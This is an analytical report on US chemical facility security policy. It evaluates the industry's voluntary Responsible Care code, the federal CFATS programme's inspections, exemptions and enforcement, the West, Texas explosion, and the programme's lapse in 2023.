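Critics of the early programme could explain the pollution findings by the lack of independent checks. From 2005 the ACC required members to have an outside auditor certify their management systems, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years. If weak verification had been the main problem, members' performance should then have improved relative to that of other companies.

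Two later studies tested for that improvement by comparing the change among members after 2005 with the change among non-members over the same years. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of industry-wide trends, such as new technology or a recession.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Both papers tried to correct for which firms choose to join, and neither result changed.

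The second result in the published study does not support Li and colleagues' earlier argument, in their 2014 draft, that certification could help where a programme was failing, as on pollution. They had based this on early evidence that members' emissions had fallen after certification. They had also argued that certification had little to add where a programme was already working, as on accidents.

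A finding of no significant effect doesn't rule out a real one, especially for accidents. The 2014 draft included only 150 serious accidents in 16 years. About 55 of them were at member plants, which had none in 2004 or 2009. A study with so few accidents could easily miss a modest improvement. There are much more data on emissions, because plants report them every year, so the pollution result is harder to dismiss.

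The penalty calculation suggests one reason certification might disappoint. An auditor raises *p*, the chance that somebody notices a failing. But if little happens after a failing is noticed, *F* is close to zero, and a larger *p* barely increases the expected penalty. The auditors were also certifying management systems, not emission levels.

Outsiders still had trouble using the data to check the programme. Li and colleagues report that the ACC refused to tell them which firms were members from 2002 to 2004, despite repeated calls and emails. They had to assume that any firm listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member throughout.

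### Are members "several times safer"?

The chemical industry often claims in its publicity that Responsible Care members are several times safer than other companies. Such a claim can be accurate even if the code itself does nothing to improve safety.

The answer depends first on which companies the members are compared with. An average for all manufacturing includes sawmills, foundries and meat-packing plants, where the dangers differ from those in a chemical plant. Comparing members with other chemical companies is fairer, but members tend to be bigger, and a big company can afford specialist safety staff with or without a code.

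Members of a code can have fewer accidents than other companies even if the code does nothing, because safer companies may be more likely to join. Suppose 100 well-run plants have one serious accident a year between them, and 100 badly run plants have four. If the owners of the well-run plants all join a code that changes nothing, the association can truthfully announce that its members have a quarter as many serious accidents as non-members. If a few of the worst members then leave because of the cost, the ratio improves again, although no plant has become safer. Selection can also hide a code's benefits. If companies with hazardous plants are more likely to join, members of a useful code can have more accidents than non-members.

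In the OSHA data on serious accidents, members did worse than non-members. From 1988 to 2001 their accident rate per plant was about 40 percent higher. In Li and colleagues' sample for 1995 to 2010 it was about a quarter higher, at 0.81 percent against 0.64 percent for non-members. These figures do not disprove the industry's claim if the claim is about injuries per worker. Member plants are generally larger, so each has more people who could be hurt, and a count of deaths and multiple hospitalisations misses most ordinary injuries.

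Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that member plants' accident rate would have been about 3.3 times as high if their owners had not joined the programme. Comparing the same plants with and without membership is the right way to judge a code, but it is also the comparison that depends most on the statistical model. An association that calls its members "several times safer" after simply dividing other companies' accident rate by its members' rate is comparing different companies instead.

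### Security

None of these studies measured security, and there is no known comparable study of the Security Code. The main studies of membership end in 1996 and 2001, before that code existed. The certification studies run to 2010, but they measure accidents and emissions, and a chemical plant with an excellent accident record can still have poor security.

Security would be difficult to study in the same way. Plants report emissions every year, but attacks on chemical plants are so rare that a site with no protection will probably go decades without one. A researcher would instead need inspectors' findings from both members and non-members, and nobody had those for the whole industry before the federal mandate.

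If the private-benefit explanation is right, security probably resembles pollution more than accidents. Guards, barriers and access controls cost money every year, and most of the harm from a successful attack could fall on people outside the site. Theft is a partial exception because the owner loses the goods, but a stolen drum may be worth little compared with the damage someone could do with it. The comparison with pollution is inferred from other outcomes, and the new fences and extra guards that GAO saw at a handful of volunteer plants in 2003 are weak evidence against it.

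Data from after the mandate began would not easily settle the question either. The mandate covered high-risk sites of both ACC members and non-members, so a comparison of the two groups would have to separate the effect of the code from the effect of the law.

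## What did the federal chemical security mandate require, and did it work?

From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the right to enter high-risk chemical sites and order changes. DHS took about a decade to build a working inspection system. By the end, inspectors were visiting regularly and finding problems, but DHS had no good measure of how much less vulnerable the sites had become.

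### From survey to inspection

DHS published the rules in April 2007 and a list of 322 "chemicals of interest" that November. Any site holding a listed chemical at or above a set quantity and concentration had to complete an online survey, the Top-Screen, about the chemicals it held and how it stored them. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), the requirement applied to food manufacturers, universities and warehouses as well as chemical makers, though Congress exempted some classes of site.

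DHS then scored each site on how likely an attack was, how likely it was to succeed, and how much harm it would do. It placed the high-risk sites in four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. The other sites had nothing more to do unless their chemical stocks changed.

A high-risk site had to assess its vulnerabilities and write a security plan that met the 18 performance standards. If the plan looked adequate on paper, DHS sent inspectors to check that it was accurate and its measures were sufficient before approving it. Inspectors then returned, typically every one or two years according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*, to check whether the site was following the plan. If it wasn't, DHS notified the owner in writing and could then issue orders and fines.

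GAO staff went along on two of these return visits. They watched inspectors test key cards, check fences for breaches, ask how deliveries worked, and confirm with local police and firefighters that they had received the site's emergency plan. These checks went well beyond those under the American Chemistry Council's (ACC) original code. Inspectors also looked at cybersecurity, although GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) called on DHS to improve its oversight of that part.

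### What a performance standard is

CFATS used performance standards, which set the result a site must achieve and leave the method to the owner. A prescriptive rule might require every site to build a perimeter fence, but DHS officials told GAO that CFATS inspectors would probably advise a large campus to put barriers around the chemicals instead.

Congress required performance standards in the 2006 law that created the programme. The obvious argument for them is that the sites varied too much for a single list of measures, which would have been excessive for some and inadequate for others. The choice probably also made the law easier for industry to accept. Chemical companies had opposed any requirement to adopt safer processes, and a performance standard left that decision with them.

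The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether each site's mix of measures is good enough. Three of the 11 trade associations GAO interviewed complained that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. DHS officials replied that different sites need different measures, which is true, but this variation also makes real inconsistency hard to detect.

Judging each plan individually is also slow. In 2015 DHS began to offer Tier 3 and Tier 4 sites a faster route that let them base their plans on a list of specific measures. Two years later GAO described participation as limited. Owners may have valued flexibility more than speed, or the ordinary route may have become fast enough by then.

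### Seven percent of what?

CFATS covered 3,242 sites in June 2023, about 7 percent of 45,000. The ACC's 7 percent was a share of the 15,000 sites under federal accident-prevention rules, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show which system reached further.

The 45,000 figure is also an odd denominator. DHS and GAO have used it as an estimate of the number of US sites with hazardous chemicals. But CISA's statistics show that more than 45,000 different sites had filed a Top-Screen survey since the programme began, and that total would include sites that had since closed or removed their chemicals. By February 2018 DHS had reassessed 29,195 sites, mostly ones whose latest survey still showed a listed chemical above the threshold, and had judged 3,500 of them (12 percent) to be high-risk.

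How each system selected sites matters more. The ACC's code missed most of the sites on DHS's 2006 high-priority list, while CFATS was supposed to cover every high-risk site that Congress had not exempted. That is a large advantage for a mandate, but it depends on the regulator identifying the high-risk sites, which DHS did poorly for years.

GAO found in 2013 that DHS's method for assessing risk treated every site as equally vulnerable, regardless of its security. DHS used no threat data for 90 percent of the high-risk sites and five-year-old data for the rest. It also relied on owners to calculate how far a toxic cloud from their site could spread. GAO redid the calculation for a random sample in 2015 and estimated that about 4,200 sites had miscalculated the distance, with a margin of error from 2,800 to 5,800.

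DHS rebuilt the method in response, and from October 2016 it modelled the clouds itself. Only about 1,000 of the 3,500 sites rated high-risk under the new method kept their old tier, and 889 had already been in the programme's records without a high-risk rating. Some of those 889 had acquired more chemicals in the meantime, but others had probably been high-risk for years with no duty to protect themselves.

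DHS also had trouble finding, and therefore inspecting, sites whose owners never filed a survey. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded, apparently by accident, and killed 15 people. DHS had not known that the depot held a listed chemical. Officials then started comparing their records with those of other agencies.

### Years without an approved plan

By the end of 2011, sites had submitted more than 4,000 security plans, and DHS had approved none. An internal DHS report that leaked that year described unqualified staff, too much reliance on contractors and poor leadership. Officials also missed both deadlines they had given Congress for inspectors to visit every Tier 1 site, first the end of 2010 and then the end of 2011.

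DHS approved its first plans in 2012. In 2013 GAO calculated that the department would need another seven to nine years to work through about 3,120 plans that it had not yet begun to review.

The harshest assessment came in 2014 from a Senate staff report commissioned by Tom Coburn, a Republican. As CBS News reported, it called CFATS "a broken program", and the committee's Democratic chairman agreed with the main findings. DHS had spent $595 million on the programme in eight years but had approved plans for only 22 percent of the sites it covered, and 99 percent of the sites had never had a compliance inspection.

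The 99 percent figure for sites without a compliance inspection is accurate, but it makes the program look further behind than it was. Compliance inspections began about a year after DHS approved a site's plan, so they were bound to lag. Inspectors had already visited 31 percent of the sites for the inspection that comes before approval. Still, seven years after the rules took effect, more than two-thirds of the country's high-risk sites had not had either kind of inspection.

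The Congressional Research Service (2014) suggested that the amount of detail DHS demanded, its management of the programme and the availability of inspectors had probably contributed to the delays. The Senate staff found that the plan form was 304 pages long, that DHS had sent every plan back at least once, and that sites submitted their plans almost three times on average. One company with 11 employees filed 1,117 pages in total.

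The backlog then shrank quickly. By 2015, GAO's estimate of the time needed to approve the remaining plans had fallen to between nine and 12 months. Compliance inspections rose from 50 in fiscal year 2014 to 155 in 2015, 1,052 in 2016 and 1,571 in 2017.

| Date | High-risk sites | Sites with an approved plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | More than 4,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Mid-2014 | 4,011 | About 880 | 22% |
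| Early to mid-2018 | About 3,500 | 2,466 | About 70% |
| June 2023 | 3,242 | 3,070 | 95% |

The new risk method had just added more than 1,100 sites to the list, and each had to start from the beginning, which is why the 2018 share looks low for a programme that had supposedly caught up.

DHS may have gained some of its speed by accepting weaker plans. One anonymous employee told Senate staff that managers in 2013 were pushing through plans with little substance in order to reach 400 approvals by the end of the year. DHS finished the year with 417. That one account is weak evidence, and GAO credited better procedures for the faster approvals.

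CISA says its recurring compliance inspections began in March 2017, so the full cycle of plan approval and repeat inspections ran for little more than six of the programme's 16 years. Members had implemented the voluntary code much faster, though no outsider had to approve their plans.

### Two orders in 3,553 inspections

DHS rarely penalized facilities. Between fiscal year 2014 and May 2018, it carried out 3,553 compliance inspections and issued two orders to sites that were not following their approved plans. At one of them, inspectors found neither the fence nor the gate alarm described in the plan. Both owners fixed the problems.

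DHS had also issued five orders since fiscal year 2015 to four other sites that had failed to submit a survey or an acceptable plan. The penalties totaled $38,691.88, or less than $10,000 per site. Fines of that size would not persuade a company to make an expensive upgrade. But DHS could also order a site to stop operating, and that threat probably mattered more than the fines.

In July 2015, nearly half of the sites that DHS had inspected were not fully following their approved plans (GAO 2019), so the low number of orders doesn't mean that sites were complying. The sample was small, since DHS had carried out only about 200 compliance inspections by then. GAO also found that DHS had no documented procedures for managing sites' compliance.

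DHS officials attributed the low number of orders to a collaborative approach, in which inspectors helped owners to comply and the department held its formal powers in reserve. Nine of the 11 trade associations said that better communication from DHS had made inspections more efficient and helped sites to meet the standards, though regulated companies naturally prefer cooperative inspectors. The approach is defensible if owners fix the problems inspectors find, which inspectors could check on their next visit.

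### What firefighters could not see

The secrecy that protected CFATS information from attackers also kept it from people who needed it in an emergency. GAO found in 2018 that more than 200 of the chemicals on the CFATS list might not appear in the inventories that sites send to local officials under the right-to-know law. About 32 percent of high-risk sites held at least one of these chemicals, some of which require special firefighting techniques.

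DHS had built a secure website to share the missing information, but only 14 local accounts nationwide had access to the names and quantities of chemicals at CFATS sites. Of the 15 local emergency planning committees that GAO interviewed, 13 had no access. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to encourage wider use.

### "Nearly sixty percent"

The best-known claim for the programme appears in CISA's *Can we Afford the Risk?* (2023), an opinion piece by David Mussington, then the agency's head of infrastructure security. He wrote that CFATS had improved security at high-risk sites by an average of "nearly sixty percent". Mussington was urging Congress to restore the programme, which had ended three months earlier, and he did not explain how the figure was calculated.

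It may come from a scoring system that DHS began to develop in 2016. DHS assigned points to each security measure in a site's plan, so one type of fence might earn more than another. It added up the points under five headings: detection, delay, response, cyber security and management. DHS scored each site when the site first submitted a plan, and again after approving the plan and completing its inspection.

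If that is the source, the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the average site rose from 50 points to 80, a gain of 60 percent. If DHS had started every site with an extra 100 points, the same new fences and cameras would have raised the average from 150 to 180, a gain of 20 percent. Neither percentage measures how much harder the sites had become to attack.

GAO made a similar criticism in 2018, finding that the scoring system did not measure reductions in a site's vulnerability. DHS officials said they had designed it to measure increases in security, not reductions in risk, and that it would be difficult to establish how vulnerable a site had been before it entered the programme. GAO suggested that the vulnerability assessments sites already had to submit could serve as a baseline. DHS agreed with the recommendation.

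A site's first plan is also an unreliable baseline. Owners who improved their security before submitting it would have started with a high score, which would make the programme's effect look too small. Others may have raised their scores on the second or third attempt just by describing their existing security more fully, which would make the effect look too large. Some of the improvements would have happened without a federal law, since many owners already followed an industry code.

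The 60 percent figure is reasonable evidence that sites had more security measures after going through the process. CISA says sites added tens of thousands of measures, including cameras, alarms and training programmes. The figure does not show that the risk of an attack, or the chance that one would succeed, fell by 60 percent.

### "More than a third"

In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023), Kelly Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security work, reported that the agency had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month and that inspectors found security gaps in more than a third of them. The sites then had to add these gaps to their plans and correct them. At that rate, inspectors found gaps in more than 600 inspections a year.

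Most of these inspections were return visits. In June 2023, CISA carried out 169 compliance inspections and only 13 pre-approval inspections. So inspectors were mostly finding gaps at sites that already had an approved plan and knew it would be checked. This is the strongest evidence that repeated inspection is worthwhile, and it counts against the one-off verification in the ACC's original code.

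The figure doesn't distinguish serious gaps from trivial ones, and CISA, which decided what counted as a gap, wanted Congress to renew the programme. It also shows that many sites still had gaps after 15 years of regulation, perhaps because owners let security lapse between visits or because their chemicals and the threats they faced kept changing. The fall from "nearly half" in 2015 to "more than a third" in 2023 is not evidence of progress, because the first figure counts sites that were not fully following their plans and the second counts inspections that found gaps of any kind.

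### Sites that left, and data that went missing

Some of the most convincing reductions in danger may have happened at sites that left the programme, because a chemical that is no longer there can't be stolen. By 2014 DHS claimed that more than 3,000 sites had reduced or removed their listed chemicals and were therefore no longer regulated. But DHS did not ask owners why their stocks had fallen, so the total doesn't distinguish companies that switched to something safer from those that closed a plant or moved the danger somewhere else.

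Attacks on chemical plants are too rare for a meaningful comparison of attack rates before and after 2007. Inspectors' findings might have shown whether sites improved between visits and whether members of industry codes had better security to begin with. CISA had carried out 10,785 compliance inspections by June 2023, but when GAO considered using the programme's data for its 2026 report, it judged them too unreliable to analyse because CISA was no longer maintaining them in a way that ensured their quality.

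## Which dangerous materials fell outside the mandates, and why?

The largest gap in CFATS, the federal chemical security mandate, was at water plants. Congress exempted every drinking-water and wastewater plant, although at least 1,600 of them held listed chemicals in amounts that most other owners would have had to report to DHS. It also exempted waterside, nuclear, energy and defence sites, but another agency was already in charge of security at most of them. CFATS and a workplace safety rule both covered ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, but neither had any visible effect on a depot in West, Texas, before it blew up in 2013.

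### Who was exempt

GAO counted the exempt civilian sites in 2020 and looked at which other rules they had to follow.

| Exempt sites | Number | What applied instead | Match with the 18 CFATS standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterside sites | About 3,000 | Coast Guard security rules | All 18 |
| Drinking-water systems | About 150,000 | 2018 water law (about 10,400 systems); EPA accident-prevention rule (more than 1,100 sites) | 10 and 13; 14 where both apply |
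| Wastewater works | More than 25,000 | EPA accident-prevention rule (more than 500 sites) | 13 |
| Nuclear-regulated sites | 69 in full, over 1,500 in part | Nuclear Regulatory Commission security rules | GAO did not compare; officials say comparable or stricter |
| Department of Energy sites | About 80 active | The department's own security directives | GAO did not compare; officials say comparable |
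| Department of Defense sites | Not counted | Outside GAO's review | Not compared |

Most of the exempt sites have nothing a terrorist would want. A campground with its own well can count as a public water system, and more than 700 of the waterside sites are for passengers or recreation, such as cruise terminals. GAO found at least 1,800 exempt sites with listed chemicals above the CFATS threshold, and roughly nine in ten of them were water or wastewater plants. The true number is higher because GAO had to rely on the EPA's accident-prevention records, which cover only 137 of the 322 CFATS chemicals and do not account for theft.

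An exemption could also apply to part of a site. If a university ran its own drinking-water system, the chlorine for that system was exempt, but the chlorine for its swimming pool counted towards the CFATS threshold.

### Where another agency was already in charge

The usual argument for these exemptions is that a site should not have to satisfy two security regulators. Two sets of inspectors cost more than one, and they may ask for different things. GAO's 2021 comparison found some evidence of this among sites that were not exempt. At least 550 of the 3,300 high-risk CFATS sites were also covered by another federal programme. One site's representative said CFATS officials had rejected a security plan written for the Department of Transportation and made the company write a new one with the same contents. DHS replied that GAO had overestimated the overlap, and that sites could already reuse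 much of their work.

The argument is strongest for waterside sites. DHS modelled CFATS on the Coast Guard's programme of approved plans and yearly inspections. Workers who enter secure areas alone need a federal card, and the government checks their criminal history and any terrorist ties before issuing it. The main difference is that the Coast Guard's rules do not explicitly address chemical theft. Coast Guard officials told GAO that theft is less of a risk for cargo passing through than for chemicals in long-term storage. That is reasonable for a cargo terminal, but less so for a waterside factory that keeps its own stocks. The Coast Guard does, however, require such sites to control access to storage areas. Three trade associations with members under both programmes said the level of security was similar.

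The evidence on nuclear sites comes mostly from officials. In a 2011 study, experts from Sandia National Laboratories visited 11 nuclear sites and found listed chemicals above the threshold at six of the seven fuel plants and at none of the four power stations. Specialists from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then judged security at those six plants to be comparable to what CFATS required. The commission regulates these plants, so its judgement is not independent. Officials at CISA, which ran CFATS, agreed with the commission and said security at the Department of Energy's sites was also comparable. Their view counts for more because Congress had excluded these sites from their own programme.

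### A generous comparison

GAO's scores overstate how closely the EPA's rules match CFATS. GAO counted a match whenever a programme required or authorised something similar to a CFATS measure, even in limited circumstances and for a different purpose. For example, the EPA's accident-prevention rule requires some sites to control how employees enter hazardous areas. EPA officials said this is meant to keep people away from dangerous processes, but GAO counted that one requirement towards six of the 18 security standards. Eight of the rule's 13 matches apply only to sites in its strictest category.

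The 2018 water law got similar credit for matching the CFATS standard on securing important parts of a site, partly because EPA guidance suggests that utilities write down their access procedures, such as the use of key cards. By contrast, CFATS required high-risk sites to control access, and inspectors checked that they did.

Even on this generous count, the two EPA programmes together did not address security training, background checks, newly identified threats, or extra precautions when the general threat rises. EPA officials from both programmes told GAO that neither required the same level of security as CFATS. An exemption meant to avoid double regulation makes sense only if another regulator does a similar job, and no other regulator did so for chemical security at water plants.

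### Why water stayed exempt

In 2009 a U.S. House committee put forward the Chemical and Water Security Act, which included provisions for water systems, but it never became law. In March 2010 senior officials from the EPA and DHS told a Senate committee that the exemption for water facilities was a critical gap. DHS proposed that the EPA take the lead in regulating water plants, with DHS helping to keep the standards consistent. In May 2014 a group of federal agencies told the president that they would work with Congress to remove the exemption, but that December Congress wrote it into the new CFATS statute.

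Water utilities had some good arguments for staying exempt from CFATS. Their associations told GAO that CFATS would repeat requirements in the EPA's programmes. Many utilities had already switched to safer chemicals without a security mandate, so the danger had probably shrunk. CFATS's most severe penalty, an order to stop operating, would also have been hard to use against a city's only source of drinking water. But that difficulty is a reason to design a different penalty, and DHS had already accepted that it would need to adapt its methods to the water sector.

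The associations also pointed to a voluntary code, the American Water Works Association's security standard, which has counterparts to all 18 CFATS standards, including the four missing from the EPA's programmes. But EPA officials considered it less comprehensive than CFATS and did not know how many utilities followed it.

DHS could offer water plants free security assessments, and its advisers carried out 389 between March 2017 and April 2020. GAO could show that only 65 of these were at sites with listed chemicals above the threshold, although there were at least 1,600 such sites. The EPA was sending DHS a list of those sites every month. DHS had not used the list to decide where to send its advisers, but it agreed to start doing so.

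### A certificate with three facts on it

Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, utilities that serve more than 3,300 people certify their own risk assessments to the EPA. They must also write an emergency plan and review the assessment every five years. The certificate may contain only the system's name, the date, and a statement that the utility has completed or reviewed its assessment.

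The EPA therefore knows little beyond who has filed. It reported that 519 of the 538 largest systems, or 97 percent, met their first filing deadline, in March 2020, but it does not check the work. Under the American Chemistry Council's original code, someone at least checked on site that promised security measures, such as fences, were in place. The 2018 law also leaves out wastewater works and the roughly 93 percent of drinking-water systems that fall below its size threshold, though most drinking-water systems with large chemical stocks are big enough to be covered.

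DHS accepted GAO's 2021 recommendation to assess the gaps at water plants and, if necessary, draft a proposal for Congress. The EPA rejected it, saying it had already told Congress about the gaps and that writing laws was Congress's job. GAO answered that agencies often send Congress proposals, and that neither agency had properly assessed the gaps before testifying.

The EPA then tried to address the cyber security of drinking-water systems without new legislation. States already checked these systems' equipment and operations in periodic sanitary surveys, and in March 2023 the EPA told them in a memorandum that the surveys had to include cyber security. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, supported by two water associations, challenged the memorandum in court, arguing that the EPA had created a new duty without following rulemaking procedure. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in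 July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Twenty years earlier, the agency had decided not to apply the Clean Air Act to attacks on chemical plants because it expected a similar lawsuit.

Self-certification therefore remained the main federal check on security at drinking-water systems. The second round of deadlines under the 2018 law ended on 30 June 2026, when systems serving between 3,300 and 50,000 people had to recertify. Large water utilities still have a legal duty to assess the risk of an attack, but chemical plants that DHS once rated high-risk have had no such duty under CFATS since the program ended in July 2023.

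### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company set off an explosion that killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. The depot sold ammonium nitrate and anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers use as fertiliser. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) shows how each of the main federal programmes missed the ammonium nitrate.

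OSHA, the workplace safety agency, requires companies with certain dangerous chemicals to study what could go wrong and prevent it. This process safety standard covers only listed chemicals, and ammonium nitrate is not listed. OSHA had set out to include substances with the two highest reactivity ratings, but it left off ammonium nitrate, which had the second-highest. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s, then gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

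Anhydrous ammonia was on OSHA's list, and the depot held more than the threshold amount. But OSHA exempted retailers, which it defined as businesses that earned more than half their income from sales to end users. Farmers are end users, so the depot qualified even though it stored chemicals in bulk. Without the exemption, the owner would have had to study the layout of the site. The Board thinks such a study would probably have shown that the ammonium nitrate was too close to the ammonia tanks. The explosion damaged those tanks, and a stronger blast could have released the gas into the town.

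The depot had an accident-prevention plan under the EPA's rule, but it covered only the ammonia. According to *CSB* (2016), The Synergist magazine's summary of the investigation, the Board concluded that neither the EPA's rule nor OSHA's standards dealt adequately with ammonium nitrate fertiliser.

CFATS did list ammonium nitrate, and the depot held many times the reporting threshold. DHS gave farmers more time to report in 2008, but did not extend this to distributors. The depot's owner filed the survey only after the explosion, and DHS issued no citation for the years in which the owner had not filed.

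OSHA's 1971 standard on explosives and blasting agents did apply to the ammonium nitrate, as it has a section on storing the compound, including as fertiliser. But the standard's title gives fertiliser dealers little reason to consult it. In 1997 the industry's main trade association told the EPA that the standard did not apply to ammonium nitrate unless a site also handled explosives, which the Board says was wrong. OSHA had last inspected the depot in 1985. The Board found that only 19 earlier inspections nationwide had led to citations under this section, none of them between 1999 and the explosion. Six months after the explosion, OSHA cited the company for nine serious violations of the section.

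The owners fixed the problems when inspectors cited them over ammonia in the mid-2000s, so they do not seem to have been defying the law. If someone had told them about the ammonium nitrate rules, they might well have followed those too.

### What the missing report had to do with the explosion

After the explosion, critics stressed that DHS had never heard of the depot. A CFATS visit could have drawn attention to the storage conditions, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests, but this was not very likely. DHS would first have had to rate the depot high-risk, and it rated most sites that filed a survey as low-risk. Chemical Facility Security News, a specialist blog, attributed many of the low ratings to location, since a rural site makes a poor terrorist target. Even if inspectors had come, their job was to check protection against theft and attack, so they might not have asked whether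 the storage bins could burn.

The gaps in OSHA's rules were much more relevant to the explosion. The Board found that combustible wooden bins had probably helped the fire spread, and that sprinklers and fire detection would probably have made the disaster less severe. OSHA's standard allowed treated wood and did not require sprinklers for fertiliser stored loose.

Nobody has settled whether the fire was an accident. Safety News Alert reported that faulty wiring, an electric golf cart and arson were all still possible causes at the Board's preliminary stage. In May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that somebody had set the fire deliberately, but it had not arrested anyone. If the bureau was right, West was a failure of security as well as safety, and a fence or an alarm might have helped. Fire-resistant storage would have helped whether or not the fire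 was deliberate.

The missing CFATS survey would have mattered most if someone had wanted to steal the fertiliser to make a bomb, because DHS could not tell an owner to protect a stock it did not know about. CFATS was mandatory, but in practice it depended on owners knowing the rule and choosing to obey it. Until DHS found the site, an owner who did not submit the survey was in much the same position as a company that had never joined a voluntary code.

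### Attempts at repair

Congress had already ordered DHS, in December 2007, to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate and check them against the terrorist watchlist. Registration would have covered small purchases as well as large stocks and given DHS another way to find dealers who had not filed a CFATS survey. DHS proposed a rule in 2011 but had not finalized it when the depot exploded two years later, and it still had not done so a decade after the proposal.

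In August 2013 President Obama issued an executive order telling the agencies to share information and find sites that had failed to report. The obvious method was to compare lists, since a company registered with the EPA but not with DHS might be breaking the law. According to Chemical Facility Security News, DHS assigned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to compare DHS and EPA records. Staff then had to remove the exempt sites and contact the owners of the rest. DHS could also order a particular site, or a whole class of sites, to file a survey.

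The agencies did not keep up the list-matching very well. In 2020 CFATS officials told GAO that matching was continuing, but EPA officials remembered a single transfer of data about six years earlier. The databases had no common identification numbers, and the same company could appear as "XYZ" in one and "XYZ, Inc." in another. Even with better software, list-matching would miss a site that had reported to nobody, because the site would not be on any list.

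OSHA tried to close the retail exemption in July 2015 with a memorandum that narrowed the definition of a retailer. Fertiliser dealers sued, and in September 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington threw the memorandum out because OSHA had in effect changed a safety standard without giving the public notice and a chance to comment. The EPA's cyber security memorandum met much the same objection seven years later. Both agencies tried to avoid a slow procedure and failed to get the change they wanted. OSHA's 2014 guidance to its inspectors has probably been more useful. It explains how the old explosives standard applies to fertiliser and lists the kinds of business most likely to store it, though it came with no funding for more inspections.

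The Chemical Safety Board could only recommend further changes, because it can investigate accidents but has no enforcement power (The Texas Tribune, 2016). When it published its findings, 83 percent of the 40 Texas sites that stored ammonium nitrate fertiliser were within a quarter of a mile of a home.

The EPA has revised its accident-prevention rule three times since the start of 2017 without adding ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals it covers. The agency has changed direction with each administration. It tightened the rule in January 2017, reversed most of the changes in 2019, and tightened it again in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it would reconsider the 2024 version. The arguments have mostly been about safer technology, outside audits and how much to tell the public.

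## What happened when the federal mandate expired in 2023?

On 28 July 2023 CFATS, the federal chemical security mandate, expired, and every site it covered became in effect exempt. The government lost its power to find high-risk sites, inspect them and order repairs, and companies lost the programme that checked their workers against the federal terrorist watchlist. Nobody measured whether the plants themselves became less secure.

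### The vote and the objection

Congress had extended CFATS four times. The House bill for a fifth extension, printed in the Congressional Record's *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023* (2023), simply replaced "2023" with "2025" in the law. The House homeland security committee approved it on 20 July, a week before the deadline. Democrats on the committee had offered ten amendments, on matters such as training inspectors and sharing information with emergency crews. According to Donald Payne, a New Jersey Democrat, the Republicans rejected them because they feared that any change would make the bill harder to pass in the Senate.

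The House passed the bill on 25 July by 409 votes to 1, and the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday July 25th 2023* (2023) shows that the one opponent was a Republican. The next day Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects.

In the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, offered to let CFATS continue if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act. That act would require every new bill to come with a report on whether existing programmes already did the same job. Peters objected to attaching it, saying that several committees still had concerns about it. Paul then objected to the extension itself. The Senate left for its summer recess, and the mandate expired.

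People usually, and fairly, blame one senator for the lapse, but others contributed to it. Peters could have accepted the trade, the House could have sent the bill over earlier, and Senate leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote later, though that would have taken floor time. LegiScan's *US HB4470* (2023) lists the bill's arrival in the Senate on 26 July as its last action. A five-year Senate version never got past introduction, and both bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025. The mandate had still not returned in late 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

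### Rand Paul's reasons

Paul told the Senate that he supported security standards against terrorism but doubted that they had to come from the government. He argued that before 2001, a company with a $100 million plant would insure it, and the insurer would insist on a fence. In his view, every company already had a reason to protect its chemicals, and he guessed that nearly all would keep their fences and barbed wire if CFATS ended.

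He is probably right about the fences, which the companies have already paid for. But an insurer, like an owner, has little reason to worry about harm it would not have to pay for. Owners can also overlook tasks that aren't directly related to making and shipping products, according to Patrick Coyle, who has worked in the chemical process industry for more than two decades. He told Chemistry World that facilities generally fix such problems once an inspector points them out, so inspectors are useful even when the owner means well.

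Paul's second complaint was that the cost of compliance burdens businesses and keeps new firms out, which he argued is why big companies often like regulation. He compared the chemical industry to banking, saying that a large bank can hire more compliance officers but a local one cannot. Eric Byer, head of the chemical distributors' association, answered in 3E, a trade publication, that 98 percent of his members were small businesses and that many of them supported renewal. This is decent evidence that small firms could cope with CFATS, but Byer's members are established companies, and Paul was also worried about firms that had never been able to enter the business.

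The lapse itself seems to have created a barrier for some fertiliser companies. In January 2024 the head of the Fertilizer Institute said they could not take on new distributors, because the distributors could no longer complete the required security clearance with CISA, the agency that ran CFATS. Greenwood (2024), in *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program*, reports the claim but does not say how many companies were affected.

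Paul also called much of CFATS duplicative and cited GAO's 2021 comparison of federal programmes. GAO had found similar requirements in other programmes, but it identified only about one in six CFATS sites as also covered by another programme. It recommended that agencies cooperate better and look for gaps, but did not recommend that Congress end CFATS, the largest programme for high-risk sites.

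His complaint about scrutiny was stronger. The Senate committee responsible for CFATS had held no hearing on whether the programme worked since Congress last renewed it. The programme's supporters in the House admitted it had long-standing faults, then passed a bill that fixed none of them. GAO had pointed out for years that DHS had no good measure of the programme's results.

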